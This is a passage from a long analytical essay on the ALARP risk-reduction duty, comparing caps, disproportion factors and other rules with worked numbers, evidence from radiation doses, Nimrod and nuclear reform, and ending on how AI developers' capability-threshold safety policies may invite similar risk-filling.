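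The table counts the whole loss of 10,000 as harm that safeguards prevent, including the developer's own 2,000. Under UKOPA's checklist, a company would normally subtract savings on its own property from the cost of a measure. The checklist notes that some companies count these savings as a safety benefit instead, which favours safety because the factor then multiplies them too. If the developer subtracted its 2,000, it would stop where B′(p) − 2,000 = 8,000g. The risk would be the same at g = 1, but at g = 2 it would be 0.077% instead of 0.0625%. If the 2,000 were compensation that the developer expected to pay to victims, HSE's principles would not allow the subtraction.

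The factor is also supposed to rise with the risk. Suppose it is 10 at the 1% cap and 1 at a risk of 0.01%, and follows g = 100√p in between. The developer then stops at 0.05%, where the factor has fallen to about 2.2. However, HSE says the factor depends on how big the risk is "to begin with". If the starting risk of 1% fixes the factor at 10 throughout, the developer must reduce the risk to 0.0025%, one-twentieth of the level under the first reading. No official formula settles which reading is right.

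### What the extra caution costs

Moving from g = 1 to g = 2 reduces the developer's benefit by 25 and society's expected losses by 18.75. If the numbers are right, that is a net loss of 6.25 on average. A factor of 10 loses about four-fifths of the net benefit available at g = 1. A factor above 1 is therefore justified only if there is reason to distrust the numbers or to weigh the developer's benefit and society's losses differently.

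Underestimated risk is probably the best reason to set g above 1. Suppose assessors report half the true risk of every design. Each safeguard then seems to prevent half as much harm as it does, so a developer applying g = 1 stops at a true risk of 1%, where society's net benefit is zero. Setting g = 2 cancels the error and gives a true risk of 0.25%. Under the same error, a plain cap of 0.25% would let the true risk rise only to 0.5%, so on this curve a duty with g = 1 is more sensitive to underestimated risk than an equivalent cap.

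If the estimate of expected harm is right on average, g = 1 gives the highest expected net benefit, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a higher factor. The case for one depends on errors tending to make safeguards look less worthwhile than they are, and there are grounds for thinking they do. The developer knows more than the regulator about what safeguards cost and gains by overstating it, and designs whose risk is underestimated are more likely to go ahead. The bias doesn't have to be large. If the true loss might be 20,000 instead of 10,000, g = 2 does better than g = 1 once the chance of the larger figure exceeds one in three.

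A second defence is that the developer keeps much of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk, so a regulator may reasonably give the strangers more weight. Haugen and Rausand, in the lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria*, add that a safeguard's cost is certain but its calculated benefit never occurs, because either there is an accident, with a very large loss, or there isn't, and the company has only paid for the safeguard. They suggest considering maximum losses as well as expected ones. That supports giving severe accidents extra weight, but it is a weaker reason for the factor to rise with the probability of harm to one person.

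### When the choice returns to the cap

At a risk of 1%, the developer gives up 5,000 units of benefit for each unit of risk it removes. If gL is below 5,000, the duty permits a risk above 1%, and the developer again takes all the risk the cap allows.

This could happen if someone leaves part of the harm out of L. If an analyst counts only 4,000 of the 10,000, the duty at g = 1 allows a risk of 1.56%, so the cap binds again. With g = 2 the risk would be 0.39%, which is another way a factor can make up for a poor estimate. It could also happen if the activity becomes more profitable. If the benefit tripled to 3,000√p, the duty at g = 1 would allow 2.25% even with the loss fully counted.

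### The broadly acceptable line as a new target

The legal duty continues below the broadly acceptable line, but regulators seldom press companies to do more there. Haugen and Rausand describe this region as one where "no further measures are considered necessary". HSE's policy on ALARP decisions at major-hazard sites requires operators to adopt all measures that are reasonably practicable "or are necessary to reduce risks to a broadly acceptable ...", which makes that level sound like a target.

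If the developer stops reducing risk at the line, the line acts as a second cap. Suppose the line is at 0.5%. The developer's net benefit is still rising with risk at that point, so it chooses 0.5%. Society's net benefit is then 21, slightly less than the 25 it would get from the full duty at g = 1. But if society's loss from a catastrophe were 50,000, the full duty would require a risk of 0.01% and leave society a net benefit of 5, while stopping at the line would leave it a net loss of 179.

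So the damage depends on whether the line is low enough for the hazard. A line based on individual risk can be far too high for a catastrophe. Suppose everyone in a country of 60 million has a one-in-two-million chance each year of dying in the same disaster. Each person's risk is below HSE's line of one in a million, yet the expected toll is 30 deaths a year. Preventing them would be worth £75 million a year at the £2.5 million per death used in the earlier fuel-depot example. HSE would take societal concerns into account and would hardly call such a risk broadly acceptable, but it would have to make that judgement without a numerical threshold, because its 2001 scheme has no lower figure for accidents with many deaths.

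One alternative is to have no lower line. Haugen and Rausand say that a related principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), usually applies where no such line exists. This removes the target, but regulators would then need another way to decide which small risks to leave alone.

### Safer technology and the scale of the activity

The duty's effect on a growing business depends on whether the size of the business counts as something it must limit. Suppose a free new technique halves the risk at every level of activity, so that the benefit available at risk p becomes 1,000√(2p). The outcomes are:

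| Rule | Risk before | Risk after | Benefit after | Society's net benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap alone | 1% | 1% | 141 | 41 |
| Duty, g = 1, activity may expand | 0.25% | 0.5% | 100 | 50 |
| Duty, g = 1, activity may not expand | 0.25% | 0.125% | 50 | 37.5 |

In the second row, a safety improvement doubles the risk of catastrophe. Each extra unit of activity now carries half as much risk, so more of it passes the test, and the developer expands to four times its former size. By expected value this is the best of the three outcomes, but people who live with the hazard might be surprised that a better safeguard had raised the level of risk that counts as "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk would rise less, or fall, if the benefit of expansion tailed off more quickly than on this curve.

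The standard economic account of this problem, given in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), separates the care people take from how much of an activity they engage in, such as how carefully they drive and how many miles they drive. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, people who take the required care don't pay for accidents that happen anyway, so they take proper care but engage in too much of the activity. Shavell finds that safety regulation usually has the same gap. For example, a rule may make a factory install smoke scrubbers but not make it produce less. Courts would find it hard to work out the right level of activity, or even to observe the actual level.

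UK law focuses on measures for averting a risk, and HSE normally judges a company starting from "the present situation" in its undertaking. On the day the technique arrives, this fits the third row, where the developer adds the technique to what it already does and risk falls to 0.125%. If the developer later expands, the duty applies to the larger business, and the question is whether staying smaller counts as a measure it should have taken.

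Some of the guidance suggests that it can. HSE's policy for major-hazard sites counts storing less of a hazardous substance in bulk as a way to reduce risk, though it warns that switching to drums could endanger the workers who handle them. UKOPA's checklist counts continuing production losses as a cost when a measure slows a plant down, so a measure can evidently include slower production. On this reading, the developer may expand only while the extra benefit exceeds g times the extra expected harm, which gives the second row.

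Treating every cut in activity as a safety measure creates a problem, because the largest cut is to stop. From a risk of 1% on the original curve, stopping gives up 100 in benefit and prevents 100 in expected losses. The ratio is 1, which is below g = 2, so the developer would have to close. If it first adopted milder measures and reached 0.0625%, closing would give up 25 and prevent only 6.25, and it could refuse. Whether it had to close would therefore depend on the order in which it considered its options. In practice, HSE avoids this by accepting that some risk remains unless the activity stops, and by asking mainly how to make the activity safer.

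A duty framed around safety measures therefore works best when the level of activity is fixed, and it barely covers growth. If limits on growth don't count as measures, the developer can adopt the technique, expand until the risk is back at 1% and collect its 141, as it would under the cap alone. This gap is serious when the main decision is how large to build or how widely to sell.

### Other ways to correct the choice

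Several other rules could bring the developer to 0.25%. They differ in what happens when circumstances change and in what someone has to know to apply them.

| Rule | Setting that produces 0.25% | Risk after the safer technique | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cap | 0.25% | 0.25% | The probability of catastrophe, the loss and the benefit curve |
| ALARP duty that covers scale | g = 1 | 0.5% | The probability, the loss and the cost of further reductions |
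| Price on risk | 8,000 per unit of probability | 0.5% | The probability and the loss |
| Full liability | 10,000, with assets to match | 0.5% | The actual loss and who caused it |
| Severity limit | Average loss of 2,500 in the worst 1% of cases | 0.25% | The whole range of severe outcomes, plus the benefit curve |
| Falling cap | A fall from 1% that stops at 0.25% | Depends on the schedule | As for a lower cap, plus the pace of technical progress |

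A lower cap of 0.25% is simple and, after the new technique arrives, gives society a net benefit of 46, close to the duty's 50. But it does worse than the duty when the activity loses value. If every design's benefit halved, developers would still take the full 0.25% risk, and society's net benefit would be zero. The duty would cut the risk to 0.0625% and keep a net benefit of 6.25. A safety margin works like a lower cap, but the regulator also has to know how large the errors in the estimates are, and developers will still take all the risk the margin leaves them.

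**A price on risk.** The developer already bears 2,000 of the loss, so a charge of 8,000 per unit of probability makes it face the full 10,000. It then chooses a catastrophe probability of 0.25% and pays a charge of 20. The regulator doesn't need to know what safeguards cost, because the developer compares those costs with the charge. According to Shavell, this is the main advantage of such charges over regulation that specifies what companies must do.

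The charge also affects whether the developer enters at all, because ALARP makes a company pay for reasonable safeguards but not for the residual risk it imposes on others. Suppose the venture had a fixed cost of 30. Under the duty at g = 1, the developer would earn 50, pay the 30, bear expected losses of 5 and keep 15 on average. It would go ahead, although society would lose 5 on average. Under the charge, it would pay another 20, which would turn its expected profit of 15 into an expected loss of 5, so it would stay out.

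If the developer were liable for the full 10,000 after a catastrophe and able to pay it, it would choose a 0.25% probability of catastrophe without anyone else having to estimate that probability. With assets of only 2,000, it would choose 6.25%, as it did without regulation. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 million of harm. It could pay a $10,000 charge in advance for the expected harm, but only a tenth of the damage if the harm occurred. For catastrophes, a charge in advance therefore has an advantage over liability, provided someone can estimate the probability well enough to set the charge.

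A limit on severity restricts the average loss in the worst cases. If all catastrophes are the same size, this has the same effect as lowering the probability cap, but if they differ in size, it can change which ones the operator prevents. The plant in the earlier example has two possible accidents, each with a yearly probability of 1%. One would kill a thousand people and the other a million. The operator met a probability cap by preventing only the smaller accident. If average deaths in the worst 2% of years may not exceed 100,000, that is no longer enough, because it would leave an average of 500,000. The operator has to prevent the larger accident, at a cost of 10 million instead of 1 million, and expected deaths fall from 10,010 a year to 10. But the operator gains nothing by going further below the limit, and the regulator needs good estimates of the most extreme outcomes, for which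 there is usually the least evidence.

If the cap starts at 1% and halves every year, the developer takes as much risk as it allows each year. On the original benefit curve, society's net benefit over the first five years is 0, 21, 25, 23 and 19. The cap reaches the best level in the third year but keeps falling, so a regulator needs to know when to stop lowering it or how quickly technology will make lower risks cheaper to achieve.

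A French rule for transport systems, known as GAMAB, ties the limit to past performance instead of a schedule. Haugen and Rausand explain that a new system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. They take this to require continuous improvement, although a new system that is only as safe as the old one seems to comply. Such a rule may also discourage a company from making a system unusually safe, since that would raise the standard for its next project.

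### Why keep a cap above the duty

A company can satisfy the duty and still run a very high risk if every further safeguard is expensive. In *Introduction to Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Köhler and Høj describe ALARP as a relative criterion, which requires paying for risk reductions as long as they are worth their cost. They add that an absolute upper limit becomes relevant when only very inefficient reductions are available. With a benefit of 5,000√p, for instance, the duty at g = 1 would allow a 6.25% chance of catastrophe. Society would still gain substantially on average, but HSE sets an upper limit because it considers some risks too likely, or their consequences too extreme, to be acceptable whatever the balance of costs and benefits.

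A cap also helps when the duty weighs risk against cost incorrectly. The duty depends on estimates of the probability, the loss and the cost of safeguards, whereas compliance with a cap depends only on the probability estimate. If someone estimated the loss at 2,000 when it was really 10,000, the duty at g = 1 would allow a risk of 6.25% on the original curve, with a true expected loss of 625. The 1% cap would limit that expected loss to 100. The cap gives less protection against an error in the probability, since both rules use that estimate.

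Köhler and Høj have reservations about absolute limits because they consider every risk estimate partly subjective, which makes a fixed number hard to interpret. They treat the limit as a reality check on whether an activity is feasible at all. This role seems sensible, and it allows the cap to be fairly crude, because the duty is supposed to reduce risk further below it. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* covers both ALARP and acceptable risk, so applicants for a launch licence can't rely on the duty alone.

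### Is ALARP only weighted cost-benefit analysis?

In the equations above, maximising B(p) − gLp is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the harm multiplied by g. Setting g = 10 with a value of £2.5 million per death leads to the same choices as using £25 million per death with g = 1.

HSE's guidance differs on whether the duty is a comparison of costs and benefits. In its introductory guide, HSE says the process is not "one of balancing the costs and benefits of measures". *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes the same test as a comparison of costs and benefits that regulators can deliberately skew towards the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis rejects any measure whose cost exceeds its benefits, while some regulators read ALARP as requiring many such measures. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict in *ALARP*. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observe in *ALARP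 and CBA all in the same game* that ALARP and cost-benefit analysis seem to lie at opposite extremes of decision-making.

Some specialists leave out the weighting. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from HSE, examines when a machine-learning model should inspect X-ray images of welds. It compares a human inspector, who costs £350 an image, with the model alone and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks the welds that the model flags as having the more serious defects. The method selects the option with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of failures, which corresponds to g = 1. The best option depends on how many welds are sound. If cracking were the only defect, the hybrid would be best when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect.

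If ALARP is a weighted sum, critics can fairly ask why the weight is so vague and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The valve in the earlier fuel-depot example had a net cost of £500,000 and prevented 0.04 expected deaths, or £12.5 million per death prevented. The same sum spent on measures that cost £2.5 million per death prevented would prevent five times as many. This is a strong argument against high factors when a government is dividing a fixed budget, but a weaker one when a private company is paying, because the company would probably keep the £500,000 if it didn't have to buy the valve.

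The formula also leaves out the burden of proof. ALARP's default is to adopt the measure, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer until someone estimates both sides. This difference matters most when the probabilities are poorly known.

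## How the duty has worked in practice

If a regulator enforces a continuing duty to reduce risk, companies should end up well below their limits. Radiation protection has one of the longest records for checking this. In most countries, employers must keep workers' doses below a legal limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle that ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. Workers wear dosimeters, so their doses are measured, whereas most of the risks discussed so far are only estimated.

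### Radiation doses under ALARA

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, sets out three principles. A practice must do more good than harm, doses must be as low as reasonably achievable given economic and social factors, and nobody's dose may exceed a limit. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) explains how these principles work in the UK. The average person there receives about 2.7 millisieverts (mSv) a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit for workers is 20 mSv a year.

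Regulators usually assume that every extra millisievert adds the same risk, about a 0.005% chance of a fatal cancer, however low the dose. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, each year a worker is exposed at the UK limit adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal cancer, which matches HSE's boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk.

Actual doses are much lower. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2008), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), gives the following worldwide averages for monitored workers in the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mining to reprocessing.

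| Period | Average dose, mSv a year | ICRP's recommended limit, mSv a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 4.4 | 50 |
| 1980–84 | 3.7 | 50 |
| 1985–89 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 1990–94 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 1995–99 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 2000–02 | 1.0 | 20 |

The newer limit is an average over five years, and some countries took years to adopt it. The average dose went from about 9% of the recommended limit in the late 1970s to 5% by 2000–02, so doses fell faster than the limit did.

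In the United States, where the yearly limit is still 50 mSv, the combined dose of all workers at an average power reactor fell by about 86% between 1980 and 2005, according to annual reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The combined dose is better evidence for ALARA than the average dose per worker, because an employer can lower each worker's dose to meet the limit by sharing the work among more people. If a repair exposes its crew to 100 mSv in total, five workers can each take 20 mSv and stay within the UK limit. ALARA also requires the employer to ask whether shielding or a different method could reduce the 100 mSv total.

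But ALARA doesn't explain all of the fall in doses. Starting the comparison in 1980 makes the fall look larger, because operators were then making extensive changes to their plants after the Three Mile Island accident, and the work exposed their staff to extra radiation. Later, better water chemistry and alloys with less cobalt reduced the radioactive deposits in pipes, and workers could use remote tools for some of the jobs with the highest exposure. Shorter shutdowns also reduced exposure, but operators had a financial reason to shorten them too. UNSCEAR's averages would also fall if employers monitored more people who received almost no radiation, or if mining, where doses are relatively high, employed a smaller share of the workforce.

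The timing of the American rule also raises doubts about its effect. Until 1994, the NRC said only that its licensees "should" keep workers' doses as low as reasonably achievable. By then the combined dose per reactor had already fallen by roughly two-thirds from its 1980 level. Perhaps the advice worked without being binding, helped by an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that compared plants' doses and pressed the worst performers to improve. Doses did keep falling for decades without settling near the limit, and ALARA probably contributed by giving engineers a reason to look for reductions that the limit did not require.

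### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably reached a hot-air duct. The danger had existed for decades, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had recently paid for a safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that each risk was ALARP.

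Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the task as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the supposedly independent adviser, supported approval without having read BAE's reports.

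The duty failed here at its first step. The gross disproportion test is for deciding whether to adopt a proposed safeguard, and the team had not understood the hazard well enough to propose one. Under *Edwards*, the aircraft's thirty years of successful flying could not settle whether the risk was ALARP.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short enough for the people who operate the equipment to use. The MOD later asked its project teams, in its guidance *Journey to ALARP*, to record which measures they rejected and why.

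The guidance also describes a problem it calls life extension "creep". In its worked example, equipment has 20 years of service left and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill two people. At £2 million per death, preventing the accident is worth £4,000 a year, or £80,000 over the equipment's life. For a risk in the second-highest of MOD's classes, the disproportion factor is 6, so a safeguard is compulsory if it costs less than £480,000. A team could therefore refuse one that cost £600,000. But if the equipment stayed in service for 30 years, the threshold should have been £720,000, and the team should have bought the safeguard. The Nimrod was still flying in 2006 largely because its replacement was late.

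### Confusion over numerical targets

Chemical companies often use a method called layer of protection analysis to decide how many safeguards they need. An engineer estimates how often something will go wrong, multiplies that by the probability that each independent safeguard fails, and compares the result with the company's target. Suppose a tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, and the overflow would kill one person. With two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, the chance of a death is 1 in 100,000 a year. That meets a target of 1 in 100,000, so the analysis ends there. To meet a target of 1 in a million, the company needs another safeguard that works at least nine times out of ten.

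The result depends heavily on the target, and British companies choose very different ones. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes use targets that are orders of magnitude apart. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues are consultants drawing on their own work and don't count cases, but they note that HSE had also found companies' justifications for their targets generally poor.

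Many of the errors they describe come from confusing individual with societal risk. The tolerable risk to an individual does not depend on how many others share the danger, but some engineers reason that if a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for each of ten people must be 1 in a million. Engineers can also misjudge who is most at risk by comparing only the number of deaths in each group. Suppose an accident would kill six of a plant's 30 operators, who work in shifts, and four of its eight maintenance technicians. More operators would die, but each technician would have a one in two chance of being among the dead, compared with one in five for each operator.

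Some of these mistakes lead to too little protection and others to expensive, unnecessary safeguards. Stanley and colleagues have seen analyses in which several errors cancelled out and left the result roughly right.

The more serious problem for ALARP is that companies can end up working to a target instead of the duty. Some aim for the broadly acceptable line, partly because demonstrating ALARP then takes less work. Others aim for a point inside the tolerable region. Stanley and colleagues accept either approach as long as the company still shows that it has taken all reasonably practicable measures, but they warn that people doing these analyses commonly "lose sight of the principles of ALARP". They give no figures for how often companies stop once they have met the target, but the method makes stopping easy because it compares a frequency with the target and has no step for checking whether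 another cheap safeguard exists.

Their own proposal is stricter for new plants, where changes are cheaper. For an accident that would kill one person, they suggest a target of 1 in 10,000 a year at an existing site and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. Both targets include a tenfold reduction to leave room for the site's other hazards.

### The Norwegian regulator's doubts

As described earlier, Norwegian oil companies' limits on their own risk were too loose to drive improvement. ALARP was the obvious alternative, but Ersdal, an official at the regulator, doubts that it can drive improvement on its own. ALARP relies on an "underlying driving force" to find good safety measures, and a company reluctant to spend the money may lack that force. It can formally comply by listing a few measures and showing that they cost too much.

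According to Ersdal, companies often fall back on cost-benefit analysis and expected present value, which shifts attention from protection towards development and growth. This approach favours the company because a rare disaster adds little to an expected value. The company also chooses which measures to analyse, and a factor of 10 has no effect on a safeguard left out of the analysis.

Ersdal suggests in the slides that the authorities would have to regulate how companies look for measures to reduce risk, clarify what they expect from ALARP and create incentives to reduce risk further. But Ersdal also says that companies would probably carry on much as before under any of the proposed regimes, and that an inspector who audits a process can find it hard to see which criteria the company used.

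### The complaint that costs keep rising

British nuclear companies complain instead that the duty is applied too strictly. In 2025 the government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to find out why nuclear projects cost so much. The taskforce accepted ALARP as a principle but concluded that companies and regulators apply it disproportionately, and that standards keep getting stricter even when the risk has not increased.

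The radiation targets are Fingleton's clearest example. ONR's lower target for the public, the Basic Safety Objective, is 0.02 mSv a year. The linear no-threshold model gives a one-in-a-million risk at that dose, which is less than a hundredth of what the average person receives anyway. For workers exposed to radiation, the objective is 1 mSv, a twentieth of the legal limit. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed. Lowering targets because doses have fallen is the reverse of risk-filling, and it means a company that reduces its doses may face a stricter target later.

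Defenders say these figures only help inspectors decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton replies that both sides treat the figures as objectives to reach, as their name implies.

Good practice can become stricter in the same way, because inspectors may come to expect the latest plant's stricter design from the next one. Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor kept its spent-fuel pool high in the building, as is normal for reactors of that type. During the British design assessment, some inspectors questioned this because operators at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, could lift fuel no higher than 30 centimetres. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

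For the same reactor, the company added expensive air filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton puts the resulting dose reduction at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that refers to the public's limit of 1 mSv a year, the risk of death falls by 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure under the linear no-threshold model. At the £2.5 million per death used in the fuel-depot example, this is worth just over a penny per person per year. Even if 100,000 people benefited for sixty years, the total would be only £75,000.

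As written, the ALARP test limits how much a company must spend on safety. Preventing 1 mSv of exposure is worth about £125 on the same assumptions, so even if that value is multiplied by 10, a company could refuse any measure that cost more than £1,250 per mSv prevented. But according to Fingleton, companies seldom make this calculation. Most of their ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments, and they often find it easier to add a safeguard than to persuade the regulator that they don't need it. Much of the industry is also close to a monopoly, which weakens its incentive to save money. The theory of risk-filling assumes that the decision-maker gains from taking risk, but a company that can pass the cost of safety on to its customers gains much less.

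Ersdal thinks companies use too much cost-benefit analysis, and Fingleton thinks they use too little. Both could be right about their own industries. A Norwegian oil company pays for a safeguard out of its profits and largely decides for itself which measures to consider, so its calculations tend to favour doing less. A British nuclear company needs the regulator's approval before it can build, and arguing delays the project, so it has an incentive to concede.

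Some companies do argue successfully for less demanding safety measures. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did so for earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Fingleton proposed several changes:

- The government, rather than the regulators, would define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry.
- Regulators would treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.
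- Regulators would review their numerical targets and make clear that companies are responsible for identifying relevant good practice.
- A test of proportionality would replace gross disproportion, and would take account of whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The second proposal would come close to letting risk reduction stop at the broadly acceptable line. This would do little harm for routine doses, because a line at one in a million leaves almost no risk worth removing. But a line based on individual risk may be far too high for accidents that could kill thousands of people, as the earlier example of a national disaster showed. Fingleton acknowledges that some of ONR's targets reflect hazards of this kind, but wants all the targets reviewed.

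The fourth would remove the deliberate bias towards safety, which is worth its cost mainly where people underestimate risks.

### What the government has done since

In its March 2026 response, the UK government agreed with the taskforce about the problem but was more cautious about how to fix it. It called the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative and gave its expert panel on tolerability until June to report, but kept the legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model. It chose to define gross disproportion in law rather than abolish it, and promised to maintain the present level of protection. It did not order regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, but promised further action if the panel's statement did not achieve what the taskforce wanted. ONR is to gain the power to consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions.

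The work has been slow. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) reports that a separate group chaired by Lord Vallance, which will oversee the reforms every quarter, first met in July. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that by the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with some of the promised clarifications of risk more than 90 days late. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for ONR's final revised principles. The barristers' chambers judged in August that nothing ONR had done so far amounted to a "radical reset".

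ONR has mostly agreed with its critics about process but insists that standards will not fall. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Chancellor in September that the regulator could be faster and still "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has shortened its guidance on safety cases and published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

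In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence, with safety risks played down and trade-offs denied. The government does claim that it can make projects cheaper without weakening protection. That is plausible for filters that save a penny per person, but less so as a general rule, because some expensive measures also prevent serious accidents.

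### American moves against ALARA

The United States has gone further. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Department of Energy, which regulates safety at its own laboratories and reactor projects, to remove ALARA from its rules.

Critics of the model argue that there is a dose below which radiation does no harm. If they are right, spending money to reduce doses below that level achieves nothing. In 2021 the NRC found the evidence for a threshold unconvincing and rejected three petitions to abandon the model. ICRP admits that the effects of very low doses are uncertain but still supports the model for radiation protection, and the British government calls it the best tool available. Richardson and colleagues studied about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain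 and the United States, and reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, with no sign of a weaker effect per unit of dose at low doses.

Doubts about the linear model are a better argument for spending less under ALARA than for abolishing it. If the model overstated the risk tenfold, preventing 1 mSv would be worth £12.50 instead of £125, and the duty would require fewer measures. Without ALARA, an employer would only have to keep doses within the limit. A worker exposed to the American limit of 50 mSv a year would face a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer from each year of exposure if the model is correct, or 1 in 4,000 if it overstates the risk tenfold.

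Average doses probably wouldn't rise close to 50 mSv, because most jobs expose workers to little radiation and operators have their own reasons to keep doses down. Doses are more likely to rise for the small groups whose work exposes them to the most radiation. Their doses over the next few years would be a fairly direct test of how much ALARA had contributed, if employers keep measuring and publishing them.

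### Conditions for success

The duty was easier to apply to radiation protection because an employer could measure each worker's dose within weeks, compare it with doses at similar plants and see whether a new method had reduced it. Employers get no such feedback on the risk of a rare explosion or a reactor meltdown. The fall in doses is therefore good evidence about routine exposure but very little evidence about whether ALARP has made nuclear accidents less likely, even in the same plants.

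The regulator's independence also mattered. In the Nimrod case, MOD operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and regulated airworthiness. After the inquiry, it gave the regulating to a new Military Aviation Authority, separate from the people who run the aircraft. At major chemical sites, the operator has to show its reasoning to an outside regulator before anything goes wrong. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) treats this as the main thing the major-hazard regulations add, because employers have had the underlying duty since 1974. Review by an outside regulator doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the company is paying attention. In one case the paper describes, the safety report went only to the safety manager and the control room, which left it unclear how the directors could have understood or approved it.

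The duty also works best where good practice is well established, because an inspector can quickly check whether a company follows it. New technology may have no established practice, and old equipment can also be hard to assess. Rushton and Finch find that the designers of older plants often left no explicit account of what made them safe, so the present owner has to reconstruct the reasoning and then show that it still holds after later changes in staff, equipment and prices.

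Finally, someone has to enforce the employer's burden of proof. Rushton and Finch advise companies to prepare that proof before any accident. On the Nimrod project, nobody with the authority to withhold approval demanded the proof. In the British nuclear industry, companies have often found the proof so hard to provide that they bought safeguards without checking whether they were worth having. For the duty to work, a regulator has to reject weak arguments for doing less and accept good ones, as ONR did when it let the Atomic Weapons Establishment build to a less demanding earthquake standard.

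## Do AI developers' thresholds invite the same drift?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems write most of their own rules about catastrophic risk, and these rules rarely mention a probability. The rules rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

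### What the thresholds limit

A capability threshold triggers safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may build such a model but must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the higher "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

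Developers may therefore cross a threshold, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model just below a threshold has no special safeguards and a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards required above the threshold remove nine-tenths of the risk. A slightly more capable model that crosses the threshold then has a risk of about 0.04%. The developer of the weaker model saves the cost of the safeguards, and the policy gives it no reason to reduce the 0.4% risk. The developer also gains if a borderline model counts as below the threshold.

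Above the threshold, the risk rises again as models improve, until it reaches the highest residual risk the developer will accept. That level is the closest thing to a probability cap in most of these policies, which usually don't state it as a number. Risk-filling would mean developers stop adding safeguards once residual risk is just low enough to allow a release.

The table compares five policies: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, and 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

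| Developer and version | What it limits | Any number | Duty below the threshold | Who decides | Can competitors' conduct loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk, weighed against benefits, with four capability thresholds | None for the probability of catastrophe | Public safety goals; an effort to match competitors' affordable improvements | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and a trust in some cases | Yes |
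| OpenAI, April 2025 | Risk from models with High or Critical capabilities | None for the probability of catastrophe | No general duty to keep reducing risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Yes |
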